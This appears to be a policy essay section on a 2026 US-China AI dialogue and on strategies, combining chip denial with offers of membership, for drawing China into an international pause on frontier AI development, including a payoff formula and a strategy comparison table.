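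After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round of the dialogue would take place in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts said its working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

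Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet. The incident channel would let each side warn the other promptly, which could be especially useful after a data centre accident that one side might mistake for sabotage. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week after the speech, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

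In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This shows a shared interest in guardrails but does not amount to an agreement on limits. A pause would need the kind of regulation that Trump rejected during the same visit, when he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

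Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in 2024, to leave decisions on using nuclear weapons to humans.

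There is no clear public record that the November dialogue took place, and neither government is known to have announced a result. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. In a Caixin opinion article three days before that date, Gilad Abiri still expected the dialogue that month and suggested that its next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system. On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of using its rules on overseas compute and advanced chips to suppress China's AI development, according to the Hong Kong site HK01.

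The military talks have a firmer record. US and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). Xi and Trump also agreed to draft an action plan for a stable strategic relationship. These contacts could lower the risk of accidental war without settling anything about AI.

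Holding the AI dialogue within the trade consultations could in principle let Bessent and He Lifeng, who also handle minerals and tariffs, trade a chip concession for an AI commitment. But a tariff dispute could suspend the AI talks, and the American side kept security-related chip controls out of the September trade negotiations. To bring China into an agreement, the two governments would need to discuss chips and AI limits together.

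### Four ways to combine pressure and membership

The earlier rule for when China would gain by accepting a pause needs another term here. D is still the harm that denial does to China, q and s are the chances that denial ends if China accepts or refuses, and Y is the cost of giving up frontier AI. If B is what China gains from membership itself, it should join when

D × (q − s) + B > Y

In the earlier example, where relief was worth 30 and China lost 40 by pausing, China would now join if membership were worth more than 10. Without any threat of denial, membership would have to be worth more than 40.

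The largest benefit the coalition could offer China might be its own halt, since that would relieve China's fear of falling behind. But if the coalition halted unconditionally, China would get most of that benefit without joining, so the halt counts as an incentive to join only if it depends on China joining. Halting first would be a better signal of sincerity, but it would give up this incentive. The coalition could do some of both by halting alone for a fixed period and extending the halt only if China joined.

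The ratings below are judgements based on the cases and arguments so far, and they assume that the coalition could stay united.

| Strategy | Speed | Escalation risk | Leakage | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial alone | Fast to impose | High | High, and rising as China's fabs improve | Low |
| Denial with an open offer | Fast to impose, slower to reach a deal | High at first, lower if China joins | High until China accepts inspections | Moderate if China joins |
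| Inclusion backed by a threat of denial | Slow | Moderate, but high if the talks fail | Stockpiling during the talks, less afterwards | Moderate to high |
| Inclusion without a threat | Slowest, and might never finish | Low from the talks, higher if the AI race continues | Unrestricted unless a deal is reached | High if both sides keep wanting it |

Denial alone is quick, but it leaves domestic chips and existing data centres out of the inspectors' reach, and gives China no way to end its decline except by resisting. An open offer to join the agreement improves on this with few drawbacks, provided the coalition publishes the entry terms on the day the denial begins. Beijing might still see the offer as an ultimatum, as Japanese leaders saw the Hull note.

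Negotiating first, with denial as a threat, avoids that immediate shock. China would probably buy as many chips as it could during the talks, so the coalition would need to hold sales at their current level until the talks ended. The coalition would also need to set a deadline, which could create the pressure to act early it was trying to avoid. Talks without a threat are the least provocative option. They would work best if Chinese leaders had come to fear uncontrolled AI, because Y would then be small or even negative.

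Nobody can test these choices by experiment. Simulations in which language models play the governments can suggest moves that planners have overlooked, but they are poor evidence of what real leaders would do. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies that simulated people or institutions, 15 of which judged their results only by whether they looked plausible. It also cites evidence that role-playing models agree with one another too readily, which would make a negotiated pause look easier than it is. In the paper's own tests against the historical record, simulations with separate interacting agents predicted a policy's effects no better than a single model trained on past cases.

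The choice between denial and negotiation depends heavily on how much time the coalition thinks it has. If it expects dangerous systems within months, only denial is fast enough, and the coalition should at least add an open offer to join the agreement to reduce the risk of conflict. With several years, it could negotiate first and keep denial in reserve. Since governments disagree about the timing, the most useful preparation is work that either approach would need, such as registering new chips, testing inspection methods and agreeing on what counts as a dangerous training run.
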